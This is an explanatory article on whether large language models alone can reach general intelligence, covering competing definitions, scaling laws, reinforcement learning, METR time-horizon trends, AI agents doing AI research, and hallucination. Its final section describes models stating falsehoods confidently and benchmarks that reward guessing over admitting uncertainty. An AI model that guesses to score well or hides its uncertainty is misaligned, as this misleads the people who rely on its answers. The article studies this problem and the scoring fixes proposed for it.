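# Can Large Language Models Alone Reach General Intelligence? The Debate and the Alternative Research Paths

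## What does it mean to ask whether language models alone are enough?

A large language model (LLM) is a neural network trained on very large amounts of text to predict how a text continues. ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini all run on LLMs. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that matches or exceeds human ability at most cognitive tasks. Researchers disagree on whether LLMs will lead to AGI, and a lot of money depends on the answer. In *Chinese Critiques of Large Language Models*, a study for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), Hannas, Chang and colleagues (2025) warn that Western companies have committed so heavily to LLMs that they may be badly placed to switch if LLMs don't lead to AGI.

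People on both sides often mean different things by "language model", "alone" and "general intelligence". Part of the disagreement is about those words, so it helps to begin with what an LLM is.

### How developers build an LLM

A language model first splits text into tokens, which are words or parts of words. A common word is usually one token, and a rare word is usually several. The model then turns each token into a long list of numbers, called a vector, so that it can do arithmetic on the text.

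Nearly all LLMs use a design called the transformer, which Google engineers proposed in 2017. A transformer is a stack of layers. In each layer, a mechanism called attention determines how much information the vector for each token takes from each of the tokens before it. In the sentence "The trophy didn't fit in the suitcase because it was too big", the vector for "it" can draw heavily on "trophy". After the last layer, the model gives every token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next. The software picks a token, adds it to the text and runs the model again.

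A new model predicts the next token badly because its parameters (the adjustable numbers inside the network, billions or even trillions of them) start out random. During pretraining, the training program shows the model real text and computes a loss, which is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the token that really came next. The loss is about 0.1 for a probability of 0.9 and about 4.6 for a probability of 0.01, so there is a heavy penalty for nearly ruling out the correct token. The program then adjusts every parameter slightly to lower the loss and repeats this over terabytes of text. The loss falls predictably as developers add data, parameters and computing power, and these relationships, called "scaling laws", are a large part of why some researchers expect so much from the method.

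A pretrained model continues text, so it may respond to a question with five more questions, because the internet is full of lists of them. Developers therefore train it further. The Stanford computer scientist Edward Chang (2026), in *AGI Requires a Coordination Layer on Top of Pattern Repositories*, names the usual layers: instruction tuning, where the model imitates good example answers; chain-of-thought, where it writes out intermediate steps; and reinforcement learning (RL) on those written steps. In RL, the model attempts a problem many times, a program or another model scores the attempts, and training makes the successful ones more likely. This pushes the model towards text that scores well, rather than text that would probably come next, as in pretraining.

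After training, a model's parameters normally stop changing, so new information can reach it only through its context window, the limited stretch of tokens it reads before producing the next one. Most of what developers add to a trained model puts useful information into that window. To use a tool such as web search, the model writes a request in a set format, and ordinary software carries it out and adds the result to the window. To provide memory, software saves notes from earlier sessions and pastes in the relevant ones. To handle images and sound, the system converts them into vectors that the model can process alongside text.

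An agent uses these pieces in a loop, acting, reading the result and deciding what to do next. On a World Economic Forum podcast, Benjamin Larsen, who works on AI safety at the Forum, gave the example of OpenClaw, an open-source assistant that people can give access to their email and calendars. He warned that this access gives hackers more to attack.

### Three readings of "alone"

On the scaling-only reading, which makes the most demanding claim, more data, parameters and computing power for next-token training will be enough for AGI. *Position* (Liao, Li and colleagues, 2026) quotes a 2022 version of this claim from Reed and colleagues, who wrote that scaling all three while broadening the training data could produce a generally capable agent. On the extended reading, an LLM with RL, tools, memory and other kinds of input will be enough. On the component reading, an LLM will be one part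 of an AGI whose other main parts work differently.

Hannas and colleagues sort researchers in a similar way. Some expect AGI from new versions of LLMs, some think that no amount of computing power, feedback or extra kinds of data will get LLMs there, and some see a role for LLMs in an AGI, though perhaps a minor one. The first group includes people who hold the scaling-only reading and people who hold the extended one. The two readings are easy to confuse because products still called "LLMs" have changed a great deal.

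Suppose someone asks a chatbot how many prime numbers lie below 10,000. The model could answer directly from its parameters, one token at a time, and might get it wrong. Many current systems can instead write a short program that tests each number. They send the program to an interpreter, ordinary software that runs code. The interpreter returns 1,229, and the model puts that in its reply. If the program crashes, the model reads the error message and tries again.

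On the scaling-only reading, that was not an LLM alone, because the interpreter did the arithmetic by exact rules that weren't learned from text, and RL may well have taught the model when to use it. On the extended reading it was, because the model chose the method, wrote the program and read the result, and we don't usually deny a mathematician credit for using a computer. The component reading could go either way. Hannas and colleagues note that plugins seem able to correct LLMs' weakness in basic maths, and they compare a network of such specialised systems to the brain's dedicated modules. Whether the success supports the component reading or only the extended one depends on whether the interpreter is seen as a main part of the system or as a tool like a pocket calculator.

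Two camps that think they disagree can therefore both cite the same correct answer as support. The example also shows why the scaling-only reading is hard to test on the products of 2026. Developers train nearly all leading models with RL, and most people use them with tools attached.

The line between the extended and component readings is also blurry. Liao and colleagues argue for systems that split a task among several agents instead of relying on a single "monolithic" model. But their examples include the coding assistants Codex and Claude Code, which run on LLMs, so a supporter of the extended reading would accept them. Chang's proposal raises the same problem. He calls LLMs necessary but insufficient, and wants to add a coordination layer that recruits the right patterns, checks whether the reasoning supports the answer, keeps a record of past commitments and decides when to refuse.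 In his view, RL does not supply this layer, because it only reshapes the patterns. Yet his design relies on several LLMs that debate and criticise one another under outside control. It is partly a matter of taste whether to call that "an LLM plus something different" or "LLMs, well organised".

### What would count as AGI?

The answer also depends on what general intelligence means. Hannas and colleagues define general AI as AI that equals or beats people at most mental skills across many kinds of task. Their examples are planning, reasoning, creativity, continual learning, understanding images and video, and transferring skills between tasks. In an interview with Mercy Kuo of *The Diplomat*, William Hannas and Huey-Meei Chang of CSET defined it more loosely as the ability to learn any intellectual task that a human can. Because this definition requires learning, it is a harder test for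 a model whose parameters stop changing after training. Hannas and Chang treat the Chinese and English terms as interchangeable, although Geopolitechs' *What is AGI* reports that Chinese academics and companies share no single definition.

Hendrycks, Song and colleagues (2025), in *A Definition of AGI*, tried to turn the idea into a number. An AGI, in their definition, matches or exceeds the cognitive versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult. They took ten broad abilities from Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, a map of human cognition that psychologists built from a century of test results, and adapted human tests for each:

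| Ability (10 points each) | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | 2 | 4 |
| Long-term memory storage | 0 | 0 |
| Long-term memory retrieval | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | 3 | 3 |
| **Total** | **27** | **57** |

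Because the ten abilities have equal weights, a system with perfect marks in nine and none in the tenth would score 90%, even if its mathematics were superhuman. Developers have since replaced both models, so the totals are weak evidence about the systems of December 2026, but the method can still be used to measure progress.

Hendrycks and colleagues deliberately leave out physical skills and economic value, although the theory itself does not require them to leave out the body. *A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution* (2026) reproduces a list of 16 broad abilities from the psychologist Kevin McGrew, one of Hendrycks's co-authors, and the list includes smell, touch and movement.

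Economic definitions are based on what work a machine can do and at what cost. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (Aguilera Briones, 2026) cites expert surveys about machines that, unaided, do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. These are things people can observe, but employment depends on more than ability, so under an economic test a delay in job losses would look like a lack of intelligence. Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, predicted such a delay at Davos in January 2026. He said that AI might beat humans at everything within one or two years, perhaps a little longer, and that job losses would still lag behind.

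Some definitions require a body. CSET's *China's Embodied AI* quotes a Google researcher who holds that "environment and agent cannot be subtracted from the definition of intelligence". Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, also counts working robots as part of AGI. Larsen's council at the World Economic Forum, by contrast, asks only for human-like performance in digital settings. If AGI needs a body by definition, no experiment is needed to rule out a text-only LLM. CSET's *China's Cognitive AI Research* finds that Chinese researchers also want to replicate emotion and motivation along with reasoning, though this is more a research aim than a test that a system could pass or fail.

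*What General Intelligence Requires* (Bakshi, 2026) summarises two older academic definitions that also come up often. Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter defined intelligence as an agent's performance across all computable environments, with simpler environments counting for more. François Chollet defined it as how efficiently a system acquires new skills, so a large stock of existing skills does not by itself make a system more intelligent.

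The choice of definition can change whether a system counts as AGI. Aguilera Briones examined the claim that current systems are AGI because they outperform a well-educated adult on many cognitive tasks. He tested it against several families of definition, using evidence from 2024 and 2025. The claim held only under the performance-based family. It did not hold under the psychometric family, the skill-acquisition family, or a family that ranks systems by level of capability. Under the economic family, it could not be judged without evidence that machines were replacing labour. Aguilera Briones did all the scoring alone, so the exact verdicts deserve some caution, but it seems right that people can agree on what a system does and still disagree on whether it is AGI.

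### The claim that AGI has already arrived

In a 2026 essay in *Nature*, Eddy Keming Chen, Mikhail Belkin, Leon Bergen and David Danks of the University of California San Diego argued that current LLMs are already AGI by reasonable standards. As Erika Johnson of their university explains, they look for breadth (ability in many domains) and depth (strong performance within them). They do not require perfection or mastery of every task, because they say no individual human would pass either test. They also do not require a human-like design or superintelligence.

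They then set out three tiers of evidence. The first is ordinary conversation, as in the Turing test, where a machine tries to pass for a human in a text chat. In a March 2025 study, judges took GPT-4.5 for the human 73% of the time. The second tier is olympiad gold medals and PhD-level problem solving in several domains, and the third is revolutionary scientific discoveries. Chen and colleagues argue that leading LLMs meet the first two, and that few humans meet the third. They answer the objection that LLMs lack bodies by pointing to Stephen Hawking, who communicated almost entirely through text and synthesised speech. The models behind the olympiad results had gone through RL, so the essay does not support the scaling-only reading.

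Quattrociocchi, Capraro and Marcus, in *Rumors of AGI's arrival have been greatly exaggerated*, the long version of their reply in *Nature*, object that Chen and colleagues have weakened the term AGI. They argue that it originally meant robust, flexible competence in unfamiliar situations, which success on benchmarks doesn't establish. They also think similar behaviour can come from different processes. In one experiment they cite, people and LLMs often agreed on how reliable news sources were, but when the evidence was thin or conflicting, the people tended to withhold judgment while the models stayed confident. Their list of current weaknesses has held up less well. They play down AI's proofs of some open mathematical problems as recombinations of known techniques, but AI systems proved much harder and more famous results later in 2026.

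A second reply, Vannacci's *AI and the human mind* (2026), goes further, arguing that the known mechanism of LLMs is enough to explain their behaviour, so nobody needs to infer understanding. To establish AGI, he would want evidence of behaviour that the mechanism cannot fully explain. By that standard, no test score alone could establish AGI. Applying this standard also requires understanding the mechanism well enough to say what it explains, but Bergen, one of the four essayists, says that we lack a detailed account of how LLMs' abilities emerged.

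### The positions at Davos

Proponents of three of the best-known positions spoke in the same town during the World Economic Forum's annual meeting in January 2026. Amodei and Hassabis shared a stage, and Yann LeCun, who won the Turing Award for his work on neural networks, spoke elsewhere.

Amodei stood roughly by his earlier forecast of a model that could do everything a human can, at the level of a Nobel laureate in many fields, by 2026 or 2027. He expected models that are good at coding and AI research to help build the next generation, which would then help build its own successor faster. This route fits the extended reading of "LLMs alone", though he didn't defend the idea in those words.

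Hassabis gave a 50% chance of AGI by the end of the decade and thought there might be "one or two missing ingredients". Kahn (2026), in *AI luminaries at Davos clash over how close human-level intelligence really is*, reports that he later named gaps including learning from a few examples, continual learning, long-term memory and better planning. Kahn groups him with LeCun as someone who thinks LLMs are not a path to human-level intelligence. That seems a bit strong, since Hassabis said on stage that world models and continual learning would be needed if self-improvement was not enough on its own, which leaves some room for the extended reading.

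LeCun, by contrast, said that training LLMs will never produce human-level intelligence and that AI needs world models, which are learned models that predict how an environment will change, including in response to actions. He made the same argument in an April lecture, according to Brown University's *In lecture at Brown, Yann LeCun discusses a new approach to AI* (2026), and later in Paris, according to The Next Web's *A four-year-old has seen more of the world than ChatGPT*.

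All three men have a stake in the answer. Amodei's company sells LLMs, Hassabis leads the development of Gemini, and LeCun's start-up, AMI Labs, has raised over $1 billion to build world models.

| Position | Who holds it | What is still missing, in their view |
|---|---|---|
| Current LLMs are already AGI | Chen, Belkin, Bergen and Danks | Nothing that general intelligence requires |
| Scaling-only reading | Reed and colleagues, in 2022 | More data, parameters and computing power |
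| Extended reading | Amodei, by implication | Faster progress through AI that helps build AI |
| Between the extended and component readings | Hassabis | Perhaps one or two breakthroughs |
| Component reading | Edward Chang | A layer that coordinates and checks the LLM |
| LLMs are a dead end for human-level AI | LeCun | World models that learn from video and other sensory data |

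## Why do some researchers expect language models to be enough?

The scaling-only and extended readings both rest on trends. LLMs have improved steadily as developers have spent more on training, and since late 2024 they have also improved through practice on problems whose answers a computer can check. People who expect LLMs to be enough think further improvement of this kind will close most of the remaining gaps. Some add that LLMs could find a new design themselves if a gap requires one.

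### What a hundred times the computing power buys

The best-known scaling law comes from Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind, who in 2022 trained more than 400 language models of different sizes on different amounts of text. They fitted one formula to the results:

L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

L is the loss, N is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens. The fitted constants were E = 1.69, A = 406.4, B = 410.7, α = 0.34 and β = 0.28. E is the loss that would remain with unlimited parameters and training text, because no model could predict every word a writer will choose. The A term is the loss added by having too few parameters, and the B term is the loss added by having too little training text.

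Hoffmann's team then built Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion parameters, and trained it on 1.4 trillion tokens. It beat DeepMind's earlier Gopher, which had four times as many parameters but had seen far less text, for about the same computing power. Here is what the formula gives for Chinchilla and for a model with ten times as much of both:

| | 70 billion parameters, 1.4 trillion tokens | 700 billion parameters, 14 trillion tokens |
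|---|---|---|
| Unavoidable loss (E) | 1.6900 | 1.6900 |
| Penalty for limited size | 0.0835 | 0.0382 |
| Penalty for limited text | 0.1632 | 0.0856 |
| **Total loss** | **1.9367** | **1.8138** |
| Typical probability given to the correct token | 14.4% | 16.3% |

Training takes roughly 6 × N × D arithmetic operations, so the larger model needs a hundred times as much computation to lower the loss by about 6%. The exact figures are somewhat uncertain because both models are larger than any that Hoffmann's team used to fit the formula, and because Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, later got somewhat different constants from the same data.

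The total loss falls only a little because most of it is E, which no amount of training can remove. The removable part halves, from 0.247 to 0.124. Small gains can also matter a great deal in long tasks. Suppose a task has 50 steps and one mistake ruins it. Raising a model's accuracy on each step from 98% to 99% would raise the share of such tasks it finishes from 36% to 61%.

We can't predict from the loss alone which abilities a model will have. The loss is an average over every token, and most tokens depend on grammar, common phrases and familiar facts. Whether a proof is valid may depend on a handful of tokens that barely affect the average. Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026), in *From AGI to ASI*, a report written mostly at Google DeepMind, note that scaling laws have predicted gains in ability well over limited ranges, but that simple ones sometimes break down. They think abilities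 could grow anywhere between linearly and exponentially as computing power grows exponentially. The argument that scaling is enough assumes that useful abilities will keep appearing as the loss falls, which the scaling formula doesn't guarantee.

Cost is less of an obstacle than the factor of a hundred suggests. Genewein and colleagues estimate that computing power per dollar grows about 1.5 times a year, spending on hardware 2.5 times, and the efficiency of training methods 3 times. Together, these multiply effective computing power by about 11 a year, which they round down to 10, or a hundredfold every two years. Spending can't keep growing that fast forever, but even without that growth, they expect the cost of running a fixed AI workload to fall at least fourfold a year. A job that costs $1 billion today would then cost about $250,000 in six years.

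Liao and colleagues try to show mathematically that a single model will perform worse than a team of specialists. If each task has its own best setting of the parameters, training one model on all the tasks produces a compromise between those settings. Suppose a problem has 20 dimensions but splits into ten tasks of five dimensions each. With a billion training examples, and ignoring constants, their formulas give an error of about 0.35 for the single model and 0.16 for the specialists. But the proof assumes that something sends each task to the right specialist, and that the single model can't discover how the problem splits up. A large network may well learn to do both, so the result gives reason to expect some inefficiency from a single model but doesn't show that it can't reach general intelligence.

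The shortage of text is harder to dismiss. By the Chinchilla formula, the next tenfold increase would need 140 trillion tokens and the one after that 1.4 quadrillion. In 2024 Epoch AI estimated the usable stock of public human-written text at around 300 trillion tokens. Developers can show a model the same text several times or train it on text that other models wrote, though Liao and colleagues warn that such synthetic data can worsen a model's biases. Genewein and colleagues think models may get past the shortage fairly smoothly by learning from data they generate themselves as they act in simulations and in the real world.

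### Practice on checkable problems and longer reasoning

In September 2024 OpenAI released o1, an LLM that writes out a long chain of reasoning before it answers. It learned to do this through RL on problems with checkable answers. This gave developers two new things to scale, the amount of RL and the amount of reasoning the model does per question.

In a version of RL that the Chinese company DeepSeek published, the model attempts the same maths problem, say, 16 times. A program compares each final answer with the correct one and gives 1 point for a match and 0 for a miss. If four attempts succeed, the average score is 0.25, so each success is 0.75 above average and each failure is 0.25 below. Training then makes the tokens in the successful attempts more likely and those in the failed attempts less likely, in proportion to these differences. If all 16 attempts succeed or all 16 fail, the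 differences are zero and the model learns nothing, so developers need problems that the model solves only some of the time. They don't need more human-written text, except for the problems themselves.

OpenAI's own results for o1 show that longer reasoning can greatly improve accuracy. On the 2024 AIME, an American maths competition, its earlier model GPT-4o solved 12% of the problems on average. With one attempt per problem, o1 solved 74%. It solved 83% when it made 64 attempts and gave the most common answer, and 93% when another model picked the best of 1,000 attempts. Making 64 times as many attempts therefore added only nine points. As with pretraining, each further gain takes several times as much computation as the last.

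RL also extracts little information from each attempt. In pretraining, the model learns something from every token. In the simplest form of RL, it may write tens of thousands of tokens and get back a single score. As tasks get longer, each score takes longer to produce, sometimes hours. Some of the recent speed-up may not last. Developers spent little on RL at first, so they could increase that spending very quickly, but they can't keep doing so once RL takes up much of the training budget.

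A bigger worry is that practice on checkable problems may not improve anything else. Epoch AI found signs that progress had accelerated on three measures, all concentrated in programming and mathematics. It did not find the same acceleration on WeirdML V2, a test that models take without external tools, although it had only about a year of data from before reasoning models. Epoch AI cautions that progress on work that is harder to check may not have sped up. The famous proofs of 2026 don't settle the question, because mathematics is among the most checkable kinds of work.

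### How fast are models improving now?

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, produces the most widely cited trend. Kwa, West and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks*, introduced its main measure, the 50% time horizon, which is the length of task, in skilled-human time, that a model completes half the time. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains the method. METR pays professionals to attempt software, machine learning and cybersecurity tasks, and averages the times of those who succeed. It then has each model attempt every task six times and fits an S-shaped curve to the results. In simplified form, the curve is:

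probability of success = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^k)

Here t is the time a human needs for the task, h is the model's time horizon, and k controls how sharply the probability of success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, that probability is 50%.

In March 2025 the best models had a horizon of about an hour, and the horizon had doubled roughly every seven months since 2019. In METR's update of 20 November, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) put the doubling time at about 3.6 months, which is a tenfold increase per year. Public models reached up to 27 hours on a new set of harder tasks, which METR needed because its old ones had become too easy. Even after raising the number of tasks of eight hours or more from 14 to 31 in January, METR (2026) considered any measurement above 16 hours unreliable.

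In *Misplaced panic over AI progress*, Marcus objects that 50% is a low bar, and we can use the formula to check how much this matters. In spring 2026, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview had a horizon of about 16 hours at 50% success but about four hours at 80%, which corresponds to k = 1. On the same curve, its horizon would be about 50 minutes at 95% success and ten minutes at 99%. METR doesn't report the 99% figure because it would need many more short tasks to measure it properly. For anyone who wants to leave an agent unsupervised, though, the ten minutes may matter more than the 16 hours. Optimists reply that the 50% and 80% horizons have grown at very similar rates, so higher reliability should also arrive, but later.

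Unlike most real work, the tasks also come with clear instructions and automatic scoring. The people who set the human times had no more background than the model, so METR compares them to new hires rather than experienced staff. In *Against the METR graph*, Witkin adds that the tasks rarely involve other agents or scarce resources and seldom penalise mistakes, and that the human sample is small and biased towards METR's peers. METR accepts several of these points, and has found that agents do much worse when people judge their work as a whole than when automatic tests score it. These problems make it hard to tell from "27 hours" what work a company could delegate. They matter less for the trend, unless performance has improved more slowly on real tasks than on METR's.

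The November update included tasks that call for judgment to test this. Kinniment and colleagues report that models were improving on tasks that are hard to score, but Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports two clear failures. METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff found none of them useful. It also asked models to score philosophical arguments, and they did worse than people.

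The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) covers more ground by merging many benchmarks into one scale. It estimates an ability for every model and a difficulty for every benchmark, and predicts a model's score from the gap between the two. Models that never took the same test can still be compared, as long as other tests link them. Epoch AI fixed the scale's arbitrary units by setting Claude 3.5 Sonnet, from 2024, at 130 and GPT-5, from 2025, at 150. In November 2026, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 reached a record 174, and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra roughly tied it. The top score had been rising about 14 points a year since September 2024.

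According to Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, five points on the ECI correspond to roughly one doubling of the 80% time horizon in the models METR has measured. At fourteen points a year, the time horizon would double every 4.3 months, which is close to METR's own estimate. The agreement is reassuring, but both measures rely heavily on tasks with checkable answers, so both could fail to measure the same abilities. A high ECI score also doesn't mean that a model can do a job. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) gave six models real tasks from Epoch AI's own work, and none met Epoch AI's standard for an employee.

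### Could language models find whatever comes next?

Even if the critics are right that general intelligence needs something LLMs don't have, LLMs could still be enough to get there if they can do AI research. They would run the experiments, discover the missing design and build it, with people supplying little more than computers and approval. On this argument, it doesn't matter much whether today's LLMs can learn continually or understand the physical world. They only need to be good at AI research, much of which is programming, where reinforcement learning has been most successful.

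On this argument, LLMs would be enough if they could invent the system that reaches general intelligence, even if that system were not an LLM. If an LLM invented a new kind of AI with a world model at its centre, LeCun would have been right about the design but wrong that LLMs could not lead to it. The argument therefore supports Amodei's forecast that models will help build their successors better than it supports the claim that an AGI will itself be an LLM.

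It also allows for very fast progress. If AI research gets faster as AI improves, each doubling of ability takes less time than the one before. If the first doubling took 12 months and each later one took half as long as the last, any number of doublings would take less than 24 months in total. Real systems don't behave like this for long, and Genewein and colleagues expect shortages and delays to slow progress well before that point, giving it an S-shaped curve. Nobody knows when the slowdown would come, because the automation of AI research has only just begun.

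One likely cause is the work that agents can't do. If agents did 80% of a research project instantly and people did the remaining 20% at their usual speed, the project would finish only five times faster. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (September 2026) predicts that the tasks hardest to automate will become the bottleneck. It also lists computing power as a limit, because testing even a brilliant idea requires a training run.

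### How much AI research do agents already do?

The November edition of OpenAI's *Research acceleration* has some of the most direct evidence so far. Between March and October 2026, the estimated share of research tasks that agents completed on their own rose from 23% to 46% for two-to-four-hour tasks, and from 13% to 35% for four-to-eight-hour tasks. These were real tasks that researchers had handed over, so they avoid the main problem with METR's tasks. But OpenAI warns that some of the rise may come from changes in which tasks researchers chose to hand over.

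Success depended heavily on the kind of work. Agents succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring a training run, 35% of those that involved launching one and 25% of those that involved writing code for the systems that run finished models. The last figure is surprising because programming is supposed to be what LLMs do best. Writing code for a large existing system seems to be quite different from solving a self-contained exercise with automatic tests. TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* adds that seemingly finished work can contain mistakes that take people a lot of effort to correct.

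Naam argues that figures like these undermine the famous charts. After adjusting for ambiguous tasks and faulty tools, he estimates that OpenAI's agents reach 80% success only on tasks of about 16 minutes, and Google's on tasks of about nine. The benchmark trends imply horizons 33 and 41 times as long. Part of the gap comes from how each side measures time, because an expert who knows the project may finish a task up to ten times faster than the people METR hires. If the gap stayed constant, real-world horizons would also soon reach today's benchmark levels, since even a factor of 100 is only about seven doublings, or two years at METR's current rate. More seriously, Naam finds that OpenAI's real-world horizon at 80% success grew much more slowly between June and October than the trend in the charts. If that continues, the gap will widen. Four months of data from one company can't settle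 whether it will, but the slowdown is a serious reason for caution about extrapolating from METR's chart.

Some evidence also suggests that agents are speeding up research as a whole. Four METR researchers spent 11 weeks at Anthropic and published METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. METR attributed about 80% of the acceleration to the use of AI, though it was very unsure of that number. It saw no sign of a major bottleneck in the next 12 months, but was not confident about that either.

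Outsiders can't check much of this because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, telling METR that the details could help other developers move faster. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) reports criticism of the arrangement because METR's access depends on the company's goodwill. The cause of the acceleration is also disputed. METR ruled out faster growth in computing power, while the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano, whom Naam cites, think higher spending and other inputs explain much of it. The doubled pace refers to well-defined tasks, so it may overstate progress on everything else.

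A small experiment avoids some of these problems. METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) randomly assigned participants one of two Anthropic models, Opus 4.6 or the newer Fable 5, and asked them to make a training script run faster. People with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what people with Opus 4.6 achieved in eight, a 1.8-fold speed-up from the newer model alone. The experiment was a pilot on a single, easily measured task, but random assignment makes it hard to attribute the result to the choice of tasks or a bigger budget.

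This progress may be expensive. At list prices, the median OpenAI researcher used $2,400 of agent time a day in October, and the heaviest tenth of users each used at least $23,000. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* describes an earlier test in which METR compared what people and agents spend to make the same progress. The task was to shorten the training time of a small language model that volunteers had already made 33 times faster to train. People spent roughly $2,500 for each further 1% improvement. With budgets of up to $10,000 per run, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 managed about 1% and Anthropic's Opus 4.8 about 1.5%, while older models made no real progress. Agents were better value than people only on budgets of at most $3,300. The models tested are now out of date, but the results suggest that agents can be good value for easy improvements and poor value for hard ones.

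OpenAI's staff think the expense is worthwhile. Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial* (2026) describes an internal poll in which 27 of 28 researchers preferred the latest internal model to a mid-career human engineer plus a model from 2024. But staff still guide the agents a good deal. In the six months before OpenAI's September report, people stepped in at least once in over half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks, and high-level planning made up only a tiny share of what agents wrote.

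The claim that LLMs will find the next design depends most on where new ideas come from. Infobae reports that pretraining researchers credited people with every central idea behind GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in September. For GPT-6.2 Astra, two months later, they described developing ideas in conversation with Codex. One credited it with key insights, and another said his own idea worked well only after Codex suggested a change. Researchers in later training and in safety monitoring still credited people with all the ideas they named. So agents have begun to contribute ideas, but only in pretraining, and only for improving LLMs rather than replacing them. One of the researchers had no confidence that people would keep their advantage for long.

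## Does hallucination show a limit that scaling cannot remove?

People still have to check what research agents produce, partly because LLMs hallucinate, meaning they present false statements as fact. *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (Kalai and Vempala, 2023) mentions lawyers who had to pay $5,000 after submitting research that cited invented court cases. Some critics think hallucination results from the design of LLMs and that no amount of scaling will remove it.

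### What exactly do the critics claim?

In their January 2025 report for CSET, Hannas and colleagues trace hallucination to how neural networks generalise. A network interpolates, filling in the gaps between its training examples. They think the brain, unlike a neural network, stores facts separately from such interpolations. They conclude that LLMs have "no explicit mechanisms" for separating facts from hallucinations, and that attempts to fix this have failed because they don't remove the underlying cause. They cite Zheng Qinghua, the president of Tongji University, who complains that LLMs cannot identify when or why they are wrong.

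The claim is not just that LLMs hallucinate, which nobody disputes, but implies that nothing inside an LLM distinguishes what it has learned from what it is making up, and that hallucination rates won't fall far. We can test both implications. Hannas and colleagues offer thin evidence that attempted fixes have failed, citing only one survey of them, from 2024. They also seem to overstate the contrast with the brain, since psychologists have known for decades that people fill gaps in their memories with plausible details and sincerely believe them.

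### Why pretraining produces false statements

*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) gives the most useful account of the cause. Three of the four researchers worked at OpenAI, which has an interest in presenting the problem as fixable, but the core of the argument is a proof that readers can check.

In their first example, they asked DeepSeek-V3, an open-source model, for Adam Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts it gave three different dates, all wrong.

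The proof compares writing true statements with an easier task, which is sorting true statements from false ones. Take a pile of plausible statements, half of them true and half false, and use the language model to sort them. If the model gives a statement a probability above a certain threshold, count it as true. Suppose this mislabels a share m of the pile. Then the share of errors in what the model itself writes must satisfy:

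error rate ≥ 2m − V/E − δ

V is the number of acceptable answers to a question, E is the number of wrong ones, and δ measures how badly calibrated the model is. (When a well-calibrated weather forecaster gives a 70% chance of rain, it rains about 70% of the time.) A question about a birthday has two acceptable answers, the right date and "I don't know", and 364 wrong ones, so V/E is about 0.005. If a perfectly calibrated model mislabels 10% of birthday statements, at least 19% of its answers about birthdays will be wrong.

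Pretraining keeps δ small. If a model systematically gave too much or too little probability to the statements above the threshold, multiplying all those probabilities by a constant would lower the loss, and training would tend to make that adjustment. Training a model to predict text well therefore also leads it to produce errors.

Birthdays are a hard case because no pattern links a name to a date, so the model must have seen the fact. Kalai and colleagues build on a method from Alan Turing to estimate how often it hasn't. Suppose a birdwatcher records 100 sightings, and 20 of them are of species that she saw only once. By Turing's method, the chance that her next bird belongs to a new species is about 20%. Similarly, if 20% of the birthday facts in the training text appear exactly once, a pretrained model should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong. It rarely answers "I don't know"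 because such answers are rare in the text it imitates.

More training text would make some rare facts common, but it would also add new facts that appear only once. Scaling may therefore never eliminate rare facts from the training data, even though large models seldom make mistakes about famous ones, such as Einstein's birthday.

Other errors come from weak models rather than missing facts. DeepSeek-V3 counted two or three Ds in "DEEPSEEK", probably in part because it processes text as tokens such as "EEP" rather than as letters. DeepSeek's reasoning model, R1, spelled the word out and reliably found the single D. Longer reasoning removed an error that critics could have mistaken for a basic limit of LLMs.

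The critics' link between hallucination and generalisation has some theoretical support. Kalai and colleagues cite proofs that, for broad classes of languages, any model that generalises beyond its training data will either produce some invalid output or fail to produce the full range of valid output. But this trade-off isn't specific to LLMs. Kalai and colleagues' own proof would also apply to any system that learns to match the distribution of its training text, whether or not it uses transformers or next-token prediction.

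### Why guessing survives later training

Developers could use later training to teach a model to admit ignorance, but Kalai and colleagues argue that developers have too little reason to do so, because the benchmarks they compete on reward guessing. Most benchmarks give 1 point for a correct answer and 0 for anything else, so guessing can't lower a model's score. A model that is only 30% sure of its answer scores 0.3 points on average if it guesses and 0 if it says "I don't know".

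They propose that each test state a confidence target, t, and deduct t/(1 − t) points for every wrong answer. If the model's confidence is c, a guess then earns on average:

c − (1 − c) × t/(1 − t)

This is positive only when c is greater than t. (Kalai and colleagues give the penalty for t = 0.75 as 2, but their formula gives 3.)

| Confidence in the answer | No penalty | Penalty of 1 (t = 0.5) | Penalty of 3 (t = 0.75) | Penalty of 9 (t = 0.9) |
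|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 0.30 | −0.40 | −1.80 | −6.00 |
| 60% | 0.60 | 0.20 | −0.60 | −3.00 |
| 80% | 0.80 | 0.60 | 0.20 | −1.00 |
| 95% | 0.95 | 0.90 | 0.80 | 0.50 |

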